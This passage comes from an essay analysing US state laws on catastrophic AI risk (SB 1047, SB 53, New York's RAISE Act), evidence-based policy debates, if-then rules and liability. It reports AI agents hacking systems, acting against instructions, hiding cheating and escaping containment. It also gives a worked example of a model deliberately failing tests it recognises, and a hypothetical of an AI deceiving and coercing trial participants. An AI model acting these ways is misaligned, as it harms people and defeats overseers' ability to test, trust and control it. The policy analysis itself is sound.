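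Wiener rejected that description. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, had complained that he was addressing "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable ones. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that "Terminator" risks, whatever the debate about them, "are not the focus of this legislation". He gave new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks as examples of the harms he meant, which he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". In July he had told Piper, "I'm not a doomer in any respect." After the veto he told KQED that people were already trying to do these things and that it was "not science fiction at all". He sounded less guarded in September 2025, when he described AI safety to Zeff, in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s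 dangers*, as an "in some ways, existential" conversation about the future.

The drafters had a motive to avoid the word "extinction". Wiener noted in his letter to Lofgren that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers", and naming extinction in the bill would have made that easier. A simpler possible explanation is that the drafters just kept the vocabulary of Biden's order. Calvin told Rodriguez that the bill took up the order's three dangers, which were weapons, cyberattacks and AI that evades human control. Neither Wiener in his letter nor Calvin in his account of how the bill came about mentions a decision to leave extinction out.

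Wiener's description of the bill is also narrower than its text, which covers models that commit crimes without human direction. A legislator who worried only about terrorists and hackers would have had little reason to include such models.

### Whether SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of extinction

In a *Forbes* column in June 2024, James Broughel praised Wiener's concern for humanity but thought the bill unlikely to have "any meaningful impact on existential risks". He argued that safety tests might not predict an AI system escaping human control, because the science of making AI follow human values is immature. He also argued that terrorists or hostile states misusing AI would ignore the law, and that many would be outside California's jurisdiction. He thought the shutdown rule and incident reports made the most sense, but warned that hackers could attack the shutdown switch on a system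 running the electricity grid.

Broughel was right that tests can fail. His point about misuse is weaker, because the bill placed its duties on developers. Even if a terrorist ignored the law, Google would still have had a duty to keep its model from helping him. But Broughel had a good point about jurisdiction, since a foreign laboratory that did no business in California would have had no duties under the bill. The amendments made after his column do not address his objections, because they mostly reduced what the bill required of developers.

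### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to its focus on the most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

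He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he did not mention extinction, and he contrasted the bill with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed that month.

Newsom's objection about use resembles the European Commission's original approach to the AI Act, and neither deals well with loss of control. A model that can escape is dangerous even if its developer intends it only for a harmless task, such as formatting spreadsheets. His objection about size was an argument for covering more models, but the law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest.

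### Two laws with one definition

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener tried to turn their advice into law with his next bill, SB 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first law on frontier AI safety and describes SB 1047 as a stricter version.

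SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

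- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity. Falls in share prices do not count as damage. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people and would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has a lower threshold and does not require audits.

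SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the demanding duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, and how they review those safeguards before release or extensive internal use. The framework must also cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company.

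New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became nearly the same as California's law after amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists what New York dropped, including outside audits, whistleblower protections and larger fines.

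New York is stricter than California in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers may not build or run a frontier model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement with it. The text published by the New York State Senate requires the statement to include only names, addresses, owners and contact details, not evidence that the model is safe, so filing it is more like registering than obtaining a licence.

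| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold in people | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 |
| Threshold in damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
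| Must be a single incident | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan or framework | All covered developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
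| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

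### An event that kills everyone

Legislators arguably did not need to name extinction, because an event that kills everyone would also meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths.

The argument is right about the definition. If a model gives expert help with a virus to a terrorist, and the resulting pandemic kills everyone, the release of the virus is plausibly a single incident, and it involves the first of the three listed acts. A model that escapes from its developer and kills everyone has evaded control, which is the third act. A company could dispute whether extinction is "foreseeable and material", much as it could under the EU's definition of systemic risk.

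A low threshold also has practical advantages. Legislators can agree on it without agreeing on how likely extinction is, a probability that RAND's researchers could not estimate. And a company that checks whether its model could help kill 60 people will probably notice if the model could help kill millions.

But a definition only decides when the duties apply. Whether the laws would reduce the risk of extinction depends on the duties themselves.

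The published framework is the most promising of them, because a company has to apply it before releasing a model or using the model extensively. If a company's tests find that a model can evade monitoring, and its framework calls for stronger controls in that case, the company must add them. The law covers development and internal use as well as release, so it avoids the dispute over how the EU's rules apply to unreleased models.

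Each company writes its own framework, which is a weakness because neither state sets a maximum acceptable risk or requires stronger safeguards against worse outcomes. If a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 60 people, the expected toll is 0.06 deaths. If it accepts the same chance of an event that kills 8 billion, the expected toll is 8 million. Both are catastrophic risks under the definition, and a framework that treated them alike could comply. California's legislators wrote that safety depends on care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but only in the findings, which are not legally binding.

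Publication might correct some of this, since outsiders can criticise a lax framework. But a reader's comment on *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a post about the earlier bill, had already warned that companies can write plans that sound good without letting the public or the government understand what is going on.

Other disclosures might give officials some warning. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, but the public may already have access to it by then. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months. An official who read an alarming summary could pass it to other authorities, but neither law lets the official order the company to stop. California also protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general or federal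 authorities, and such a report can come while there is still time to act.

Incident reports are less suited to extinction. Both states define four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.

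The fourth kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be harmed, but deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This is the most useful early warning in either law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some of the other kinds to cases of actual harm. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the escape of a model's weights, or a serious failure of its controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

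An incident report, whether due within 15 days or 72 hours, could prevent a larger incident, but only if humanity survives the first serious failure and someone acts on the report.

Nobody could collect a fine after an extinction either, but a state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework before anyone is harmed. The threat of a fine might persuade a company to follow its framework, but it is a weak threat, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalty clause in each law does not apply to them.

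SB 1047 would have protected better against extinction. It would have banned the release or ordinary use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a court could have enforced the ban before any harm occurred, but only if the attorney general learned of the danger in time and convinced a judge that it was real. The two laws that passed keep a low threshold for catastrophe but leave out the ban, so they cover extinction but give no one the power to stop a company that is about to cause it.

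### A loss of control with no single incident

Some people expect humanity to lose control of AI gradually. Suppose over twenty years banks, ministries and power companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because the systems decide faster and usually better than human staff. Eventually nobody understands how the economy works well enough to take the decisions back. If the systems then neglect something people need to survive, people may be unable to correct them.

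The users in this story gave control away, so no model has evaded their control. No single day brings 51 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Under the California and New York definitions, catastrophic risk exists only once a single incident on that scale is foreseeable, and by then the users' dependence may be too deep to undo. The EU's Code of Practice fits this case better, because its definition of loss of control requires neither deaths nor a single incident.

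The wording also leaves out harm that accumulates. If a model caused 20 separate accidents that each killed 10 people, 200 people would die but no accident would meet the threshold. A court might treat closely linked accidents as one incident, since neither statute defines what counts as one. SB 1047 had partly addressed this problem for cyberattacks. Its June 2024 version counted damage "over multiple related incidents", and the later text referred to a "series of cyberattacks". The bill's open-ended category of other grave harms might have covered more, although a lawyer would still have had to show that a gradual loss of control was comparable to mass casualties.

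The narrower wording is reasonable because a company has to know what to test for, and an attorney general has to prove that it failed. Both are easier with a single incident, which has a date, a cause and a count of victims. A slow loss of control involves thousands of customers, each making a choice that looks sensible, and one developer's framework could do little about most of those choices. That is a good reason to leave a duty to prevent slow loss of control out of these laws, but it means neither state has a rule covering this route to extinction.

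### The first year in force

SB 53 has applied throughout 2026, but the public can see little of how it works because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by the same date.

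In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during testing. Whether OpenAI had to report this to California depends on the definition of an incident. If the intrusion injured nobody and caused less than a billion dollars of damage, OpenAI had to report it only if the agent used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exemption for testing might not apply, because it covers only tests designed to provoke that behaviour. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued more simply that the agent's controls had failed and that this increased the risk of critical harm.

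New York cannot enforce the amended RAISE Act until 2027, and both states may lose their laws before they have much experience with them. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says these two laws could be prime targets. California's definition could survive even if the state's law is struck down, because the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, borrows it.

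## 2024–2026: the argument over legislating before the evidence is in

SB 1047 failed in 2024 partly because its critics thought there was too little evidence to justify it. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" in his veto message. The same year, seventeen researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, wrote that governments should hold risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all three statements and argues against them.

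For most products, regulators can meet such a standard of evidence by counting injuries. They can't do that for extinction, so legislators have to decide whether arguments and indirect signs are enough to act on now.

### Probabilities without a method

Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written an early reply to the extinction statement, and Sayash Kapoor, his colleague at Princeton, made the most detailed case for waiting. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues roughly as follows:

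1. A government may restrict people's freedom only for reasons it can justify to the people who bear the cost.
2. If the reason is a chance of extinction, the justification needs a well-founded estimate of that chance.
3. Nobody has a well-founded estimate for AI.
4. Governments should therefore not restrict AI development on this ground.

Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class, as car insurers do with the accident records of similar drivers. They can also use a tested model. Astronomers, for example, can work out how often large asteroid impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would wreck agriculture. Extinction from AI has neither a reference class nor a tested model, so forecasters have to use their own judgement.

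Their judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows their estimates, with a quarter of each group below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper.

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
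|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | close to 0 |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the upper and lower quartiles among the AI experts alone differ by a factor of 48. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

A good record can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the second forecaster errs on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Under a common scoring rule, their average scores differ by around 1 in 10,000, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck on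 any one score. That effect averages out only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take about 10,000 squared, or a hundred million, forecasts to tell the two apart.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that the published estimates of extinction risk are opinions, and a legislator who quotes 3 percent as a measurement is making a mistake. But unreliable estimates could be too low as well as too high, as Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment under their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They had also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle of legitimate government is a much weaker objection to a law that only requires a company to submit a report.

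The demand for a well-founded estimate is the weak step in this argument. Congress banned biological weapons without calculating the probability of an attack. But Congress knew that such weapons work, and nobody has similarly shown that an AI system could or would overpower humanity.

### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the usual argument that AI systems would seek power over people. He takes his version from Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful systems that pursue goals, and will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith also argues that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that only look good enough to use. He concludes that some of the flawed systems will seek power over people, and that the problem will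 grow until humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

Much of this depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- power would help with a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents will therefore pursue power;
- they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good.

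Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim about disempowering humanity, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

Researchers have trained systems that pursue the wrong goal. One program was rewarded when it saw few dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad replies that such programs are very simple, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it said no on moral grounds.

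He also considers a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and being shut down closes them. Thorstad objects that we can't learn which values a trained system will have by counting the possible ones. A decent person is unlikely to commit a crime against an old woman crossing the road, even though there are many they could commit.

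Thorstad concludes that policymakers' "unprecedented" concern needs a "correspondingly strong argument", and his examples of that concern include SB 1047. He is right that nobody has proved that an AI that seeks some power would go on to disempower humanity. But the exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a model can answer a moral question well and still act badly during a long task. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had recently acted "against instructions", launched cyberattacks and altered answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). That behaviour is far short of taking over the world, but it is a reason not to infer good conduct from good answers.

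Thorstad's criticism also does not apply to misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen already has the motive, so the case for a law against that danger does not depend on the goals of AI systems.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and keep functioning.

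They expect AI to spread gradually, because organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. A robot that steals paperclips when sent to buy them "as quickly as possible" would not get a more important job. They also think the best defences against misuse lie outside the model. A model that drafts a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but a spam filter can detect a fraudulent campaign. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials.

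They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, for instance by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One leak or one cheaper training method could defeat such a policy. Their newer essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), estimates that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. It also notes that the US government once restricted encryption software as dangerous, then gave up, and that encryption now protects online banking.

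According to the newer essay, an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs unusually good reasons if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models was precautionary and would have restricted companies for what criminals might do. But if a model escapes from its developer, the developer is directly responsible, so a restriction aimed at loss of control is less extraordinary by the essay's standard.

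Resilience works well against dangers that people survive. It also helps against misuse at any scale, since screening that stops a small attack may stop a large one. It helps less when an AI escapes control inside a laboratory. Customers may adopt AI cautiously, but the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing, before customers could decide whether to adopt it. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the first effects of AI may be gradual but denies that this makes the technology ordinary.

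Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two approaches conflict. Open models give more people defensive tools but could also release an uncontrollable superintelligence, so a compromise may serve neither aim. By 2026 they also conceded that governments had done little about resilience, and warned that continued neglect would force governments to take harsher measures.

### Rules that fix the wrong thing

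Another argument for waiting is that detailed mandates can freeze "early assumptions into law", as Carvão, Adler and colleagues warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). The EU's first draft of the AI Act, for example, sorted systems by intended purpose, and within two years ChatGPT had exposed the limits of that approach.

Thresholds based on training compute may become outdated in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by Bengio with more than 100 contributing experts, finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computation while a model is in use. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing 10^26 operations in training.

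A rule can also apply at the wrong moment. The advocacy group Encode quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not address those risks, and would lengthen the time that only the company has access to a model.

These are good reasons to make rules easy to change, and legislators have partly done so. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates. But the same reasons do little to justify having no rules, because legislators who wait may not understand the technology any better when they write them.

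### The case for acting now

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Extinction is irreversible, so a legislature that waits too long cannot correct the mistake.
2. A demand for proof favours inaction, partly because companies hold much of the evidence.
3. Controls are easier to impose before people depend on a technology.
4. Legislators should therefore impose some duties before the evidence is conclusive.

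The two possible errors are unequal because extinction is irreversible, whereas Congress can repeal a bad statute, as the retreat on encryption suggests, though nobody recovers the benefits lost in the meantime. But irreversibility alone is not enough to justify a law. An alien invasion might also be irreversible, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about one. The danger must also be plausible enough to take seriously. Informed people disagree about whether extinction from AI meets that test, but far more of them think it does than think an alien invasion does.

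Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of documented harm doesn't show that AI is safe. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate. One guide for businesses warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

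Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with those from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They note that five of the seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence had business ties that their article did not list. Such ties are a reason to check who is asking for delay, but they do not make the request wrong. Large studies had already linked smoking to cancer by 1965, when a doctor urged Congress not to act hastily on tobacco, but no comparable evidence exists for extinction from AI.

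The argument about timing comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, who described the problem in 1980. Governments can steer a new technology early on, before they know what its effects will be, but by the time they know, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Carvão and colleagues call this the Collingridge dilemma. AI is becoming entrenched quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of users at almost a billion and notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models after releasing them.

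The dilemma only partly supports acting now, because it also implies that early rules will be based on bad guesses. Late control can still work. In the early decades of the car, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety, and governments imposed safety rules long after cars had become indispensable. Many people died in the meantime, but society survived and was still able to write the rules.

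### Laws that generate evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs warned that conclusive evidence may arrive too late for governments to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

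The dilemma is especially sharp for loss of control. The safety report, which considered evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems could not yet cause it. But the experts could not reliably determine whether current capabilities would grow into such a risk, or when a model would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards. The report also "does not make specific policy recommendations", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

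Casper and colleagues propose a way to legislate before the evidence is in. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information.

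"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. Requiring companies to document dangers also changes their behaviour, because ignoring a danger is riskier for a company when courts or officials can read its records.

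The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto reached a similar view in June 2025. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group argued that evidence can include more than observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had known more about the dangers than the public did, and advised California to adopt policies that would make such knowledge public. SB 53 followed much of this advice but did not require outside assessments.

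People on both sides accept measures like these. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends reporting requirements and whistleblower protection because they would help however AI develops. In May 2026 Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden, jointly called for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether the state should be able to stop a developer before any harm occurs. A law that only generates evidence postpones that decision, and an official who receives alarming evidence may have no power to act on it.

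### If-then rules

Under an if-then rule, legislators write a strict duty now, but it takes effect only if a model shows a specified capability. People can support the rule without agreeing on how likely that is. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be that capable gives up little by agreeing, and someone who fears it gets a law that is ready in time.

A statute could, for example, cover any model that copies itself to an outside computer and keeps running there in at least 10 of 100 trials. The developer might then be allowed to run the model only in a sealed environment until a regulator approves the safeguards. This trigger is clearer than most, but the figure of 10 is arbitrary. In a statement distributed by AAP, one commentator on the safety report called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

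Someone then has to run the trials. The developer has the staff and full access to the model, but loses money if the trigger is met. An outside auditor has less at stake, though one the developer pays may want to be hired again. A government has the best claim to independence, but needs experts and legal powers before the test is due.

The United States acted without such preparation in 2026. The White House had "no specific authority to block model deployment" when it asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model because of concerns about cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Lawfare reports that officials cut off access to Mythos and held back OpenAI's newest model in June, then lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI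 had first offered its model only to "trusted partners" so that the government could assess it. The government was acting on an if-then principle, but officials chose the trigger and the response as they went along.

*Radical Optionality*, a policy paper, argues that governments should build this capacity now because they will need it whatever AI turns out to do. It assumes that transformative AI, comparable in effect to the industrial revolution, could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that it will require some government oversight, and that institutions take years to build. The version on the website of LawAI, a legal research institute, does not defend the ten-year assumption. The assumption about institutions is sound. The EU passed the AI Act two years before it could enforce the rules on the most powerful models, and then began with an evaluation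 unit of 36 people.

Even a well-staffed regulator may get a false result. The safety report finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose the model in this example would succeed in 30 percent of attempts outside a test, but recognises 95 of the 100 trials as tests and fails them on purpose. It can succeed in at most five trials, so it never reaches the threshold of 10, and the testers have a one in six chance of seeing no successes. The regulator would conclude that the duty does not apply, even though the model can escape.

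This weakness matters most for loss of control, because the rule is meant to catch models that deceive their overseers. It matters less for misuse, because a criminal who gets help from a model has to draw the capability out, and skilled testers can try the same methods.

Legislators could use a trigger that a model can't influence as easily, such as computing power, but computing power is a poor measure of what the model can do. They could also use real incidents, if regulators hear about them. Herbosch describes two further incidents from May and June 2026, involving the software service RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, that became known only later. After the year's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones. An incident trigger would still take effect only after something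 had gone wrong, so it would help only if people survived the first failure.

A stricter version would reverse the burden of proof, so that the duty applies unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability. Several companies voluntarily did something similar in 2025 when they added safeguards against biological weapons. As models improve and tests become less reliable, however, developers may be unable to prove that any advanced model is safe, and the if-then rule would become an ordinary restriction on all of them. California's legislators dropped a similar test from an early version of SB 1047.

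## Why liability and cost-benefit rules fit extinction badly

In the United States, people hurt by a dangerous product usually sue its maker, and officials usually justify a safety rule by showing that its benefits exceed its costs. But a lawsuit requires a survivor to bring it and a defendant who can pay, and extinction would leave neither. A cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, which for most products comes from past accidents, and human extinction has no precedent.

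### What damages can't reach

Tort law, which covers liability for injuries, can narrow the gap between a company's interests and everyone else's. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil describes a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If a life is worth $10 million, a round figure close to those US agencies have used, the expected loss to the world's 8 billion people is 8,000 lives, or $80 billion. The company will go ahead unless the law makes it bear that loss.

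Ordinary damages won't work here, because nobody can sue after an extinction or a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Even if the courts survive, a company that kills a million people would owe about $10 trillion and go bankrupt long before paying it all. Insurance adds little, because Weil believes policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI, puts the limit of private insurance somewhat higher, in the low tens of billions, and describes larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as all but uninsurable.

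Insurers need to be able to assess how likely a loss is, and they want its maximum size to be limited. Both conditions are among the classical criteria that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies to AI, and extinction meets neither. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no commercial insurer could cover existential risks, but suggests that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge companies a premium based on the risk. A premium paid in advance could deter recklessness even if the government could never pay the claim. However, setting the premium would still require an estimate of how likely the loss is.

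Liability is also hard to establish after smaller accidents. An injured person must normally prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take some reasonable precaution. That is difficult when nobody knows how to make the system safe, and Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that courts don't count "not building it" as a precaution. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to dynamite blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability.

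Illinois's SB 3444 would instead protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and met other conditions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the protection would apply to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would remove liability for the largest harms a court could still deal with, while leaving it in place for smaller ones.

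### Charging for near misses

Extinction would leave no one to sue, so Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, when a system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse. They would owe punitive damages on top of compensation.

In his example, a company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. Some fall ill and sue. This failure shows that the system will pursue a goal by means its developer never wanted. The company was lucky that the failure was so limited, because it could not have been sure of that when it released the system.

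*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uninsurable risk, meaning the harm too large for anyone to pay for, multiplied by its probability when the company trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total for everyone the system injured. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

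Under the odds Weil uses as an illustration in his interview with AXRP, the trial system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per death, N is $81 billion. If 200 patients each suffered $500,000 of harm, and their injuries were equally relevant to the larger danger, each would receive $405 million in punitive damages.

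Now suppose the system deceived only 100 of them, and gave the other 100 the wrong dose because of an arithmetic error. Precautions that halve the deception would also halve the risk of catastrophe, so EP is 1 for the deceived patients. Precautions that halve the dosing errors would cut that risk by only 10 percent, so EP is 0.2 for the others. The average EP is 0.6. Each deceived patient would get $675 million and each of the others $135 million. The total is still $81 billion. The company could have reduced this total by making catastrophe less likely, but not by injuring fewer patients, unless it prevented such injuries altogether.

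### Objections to Weil's scheme

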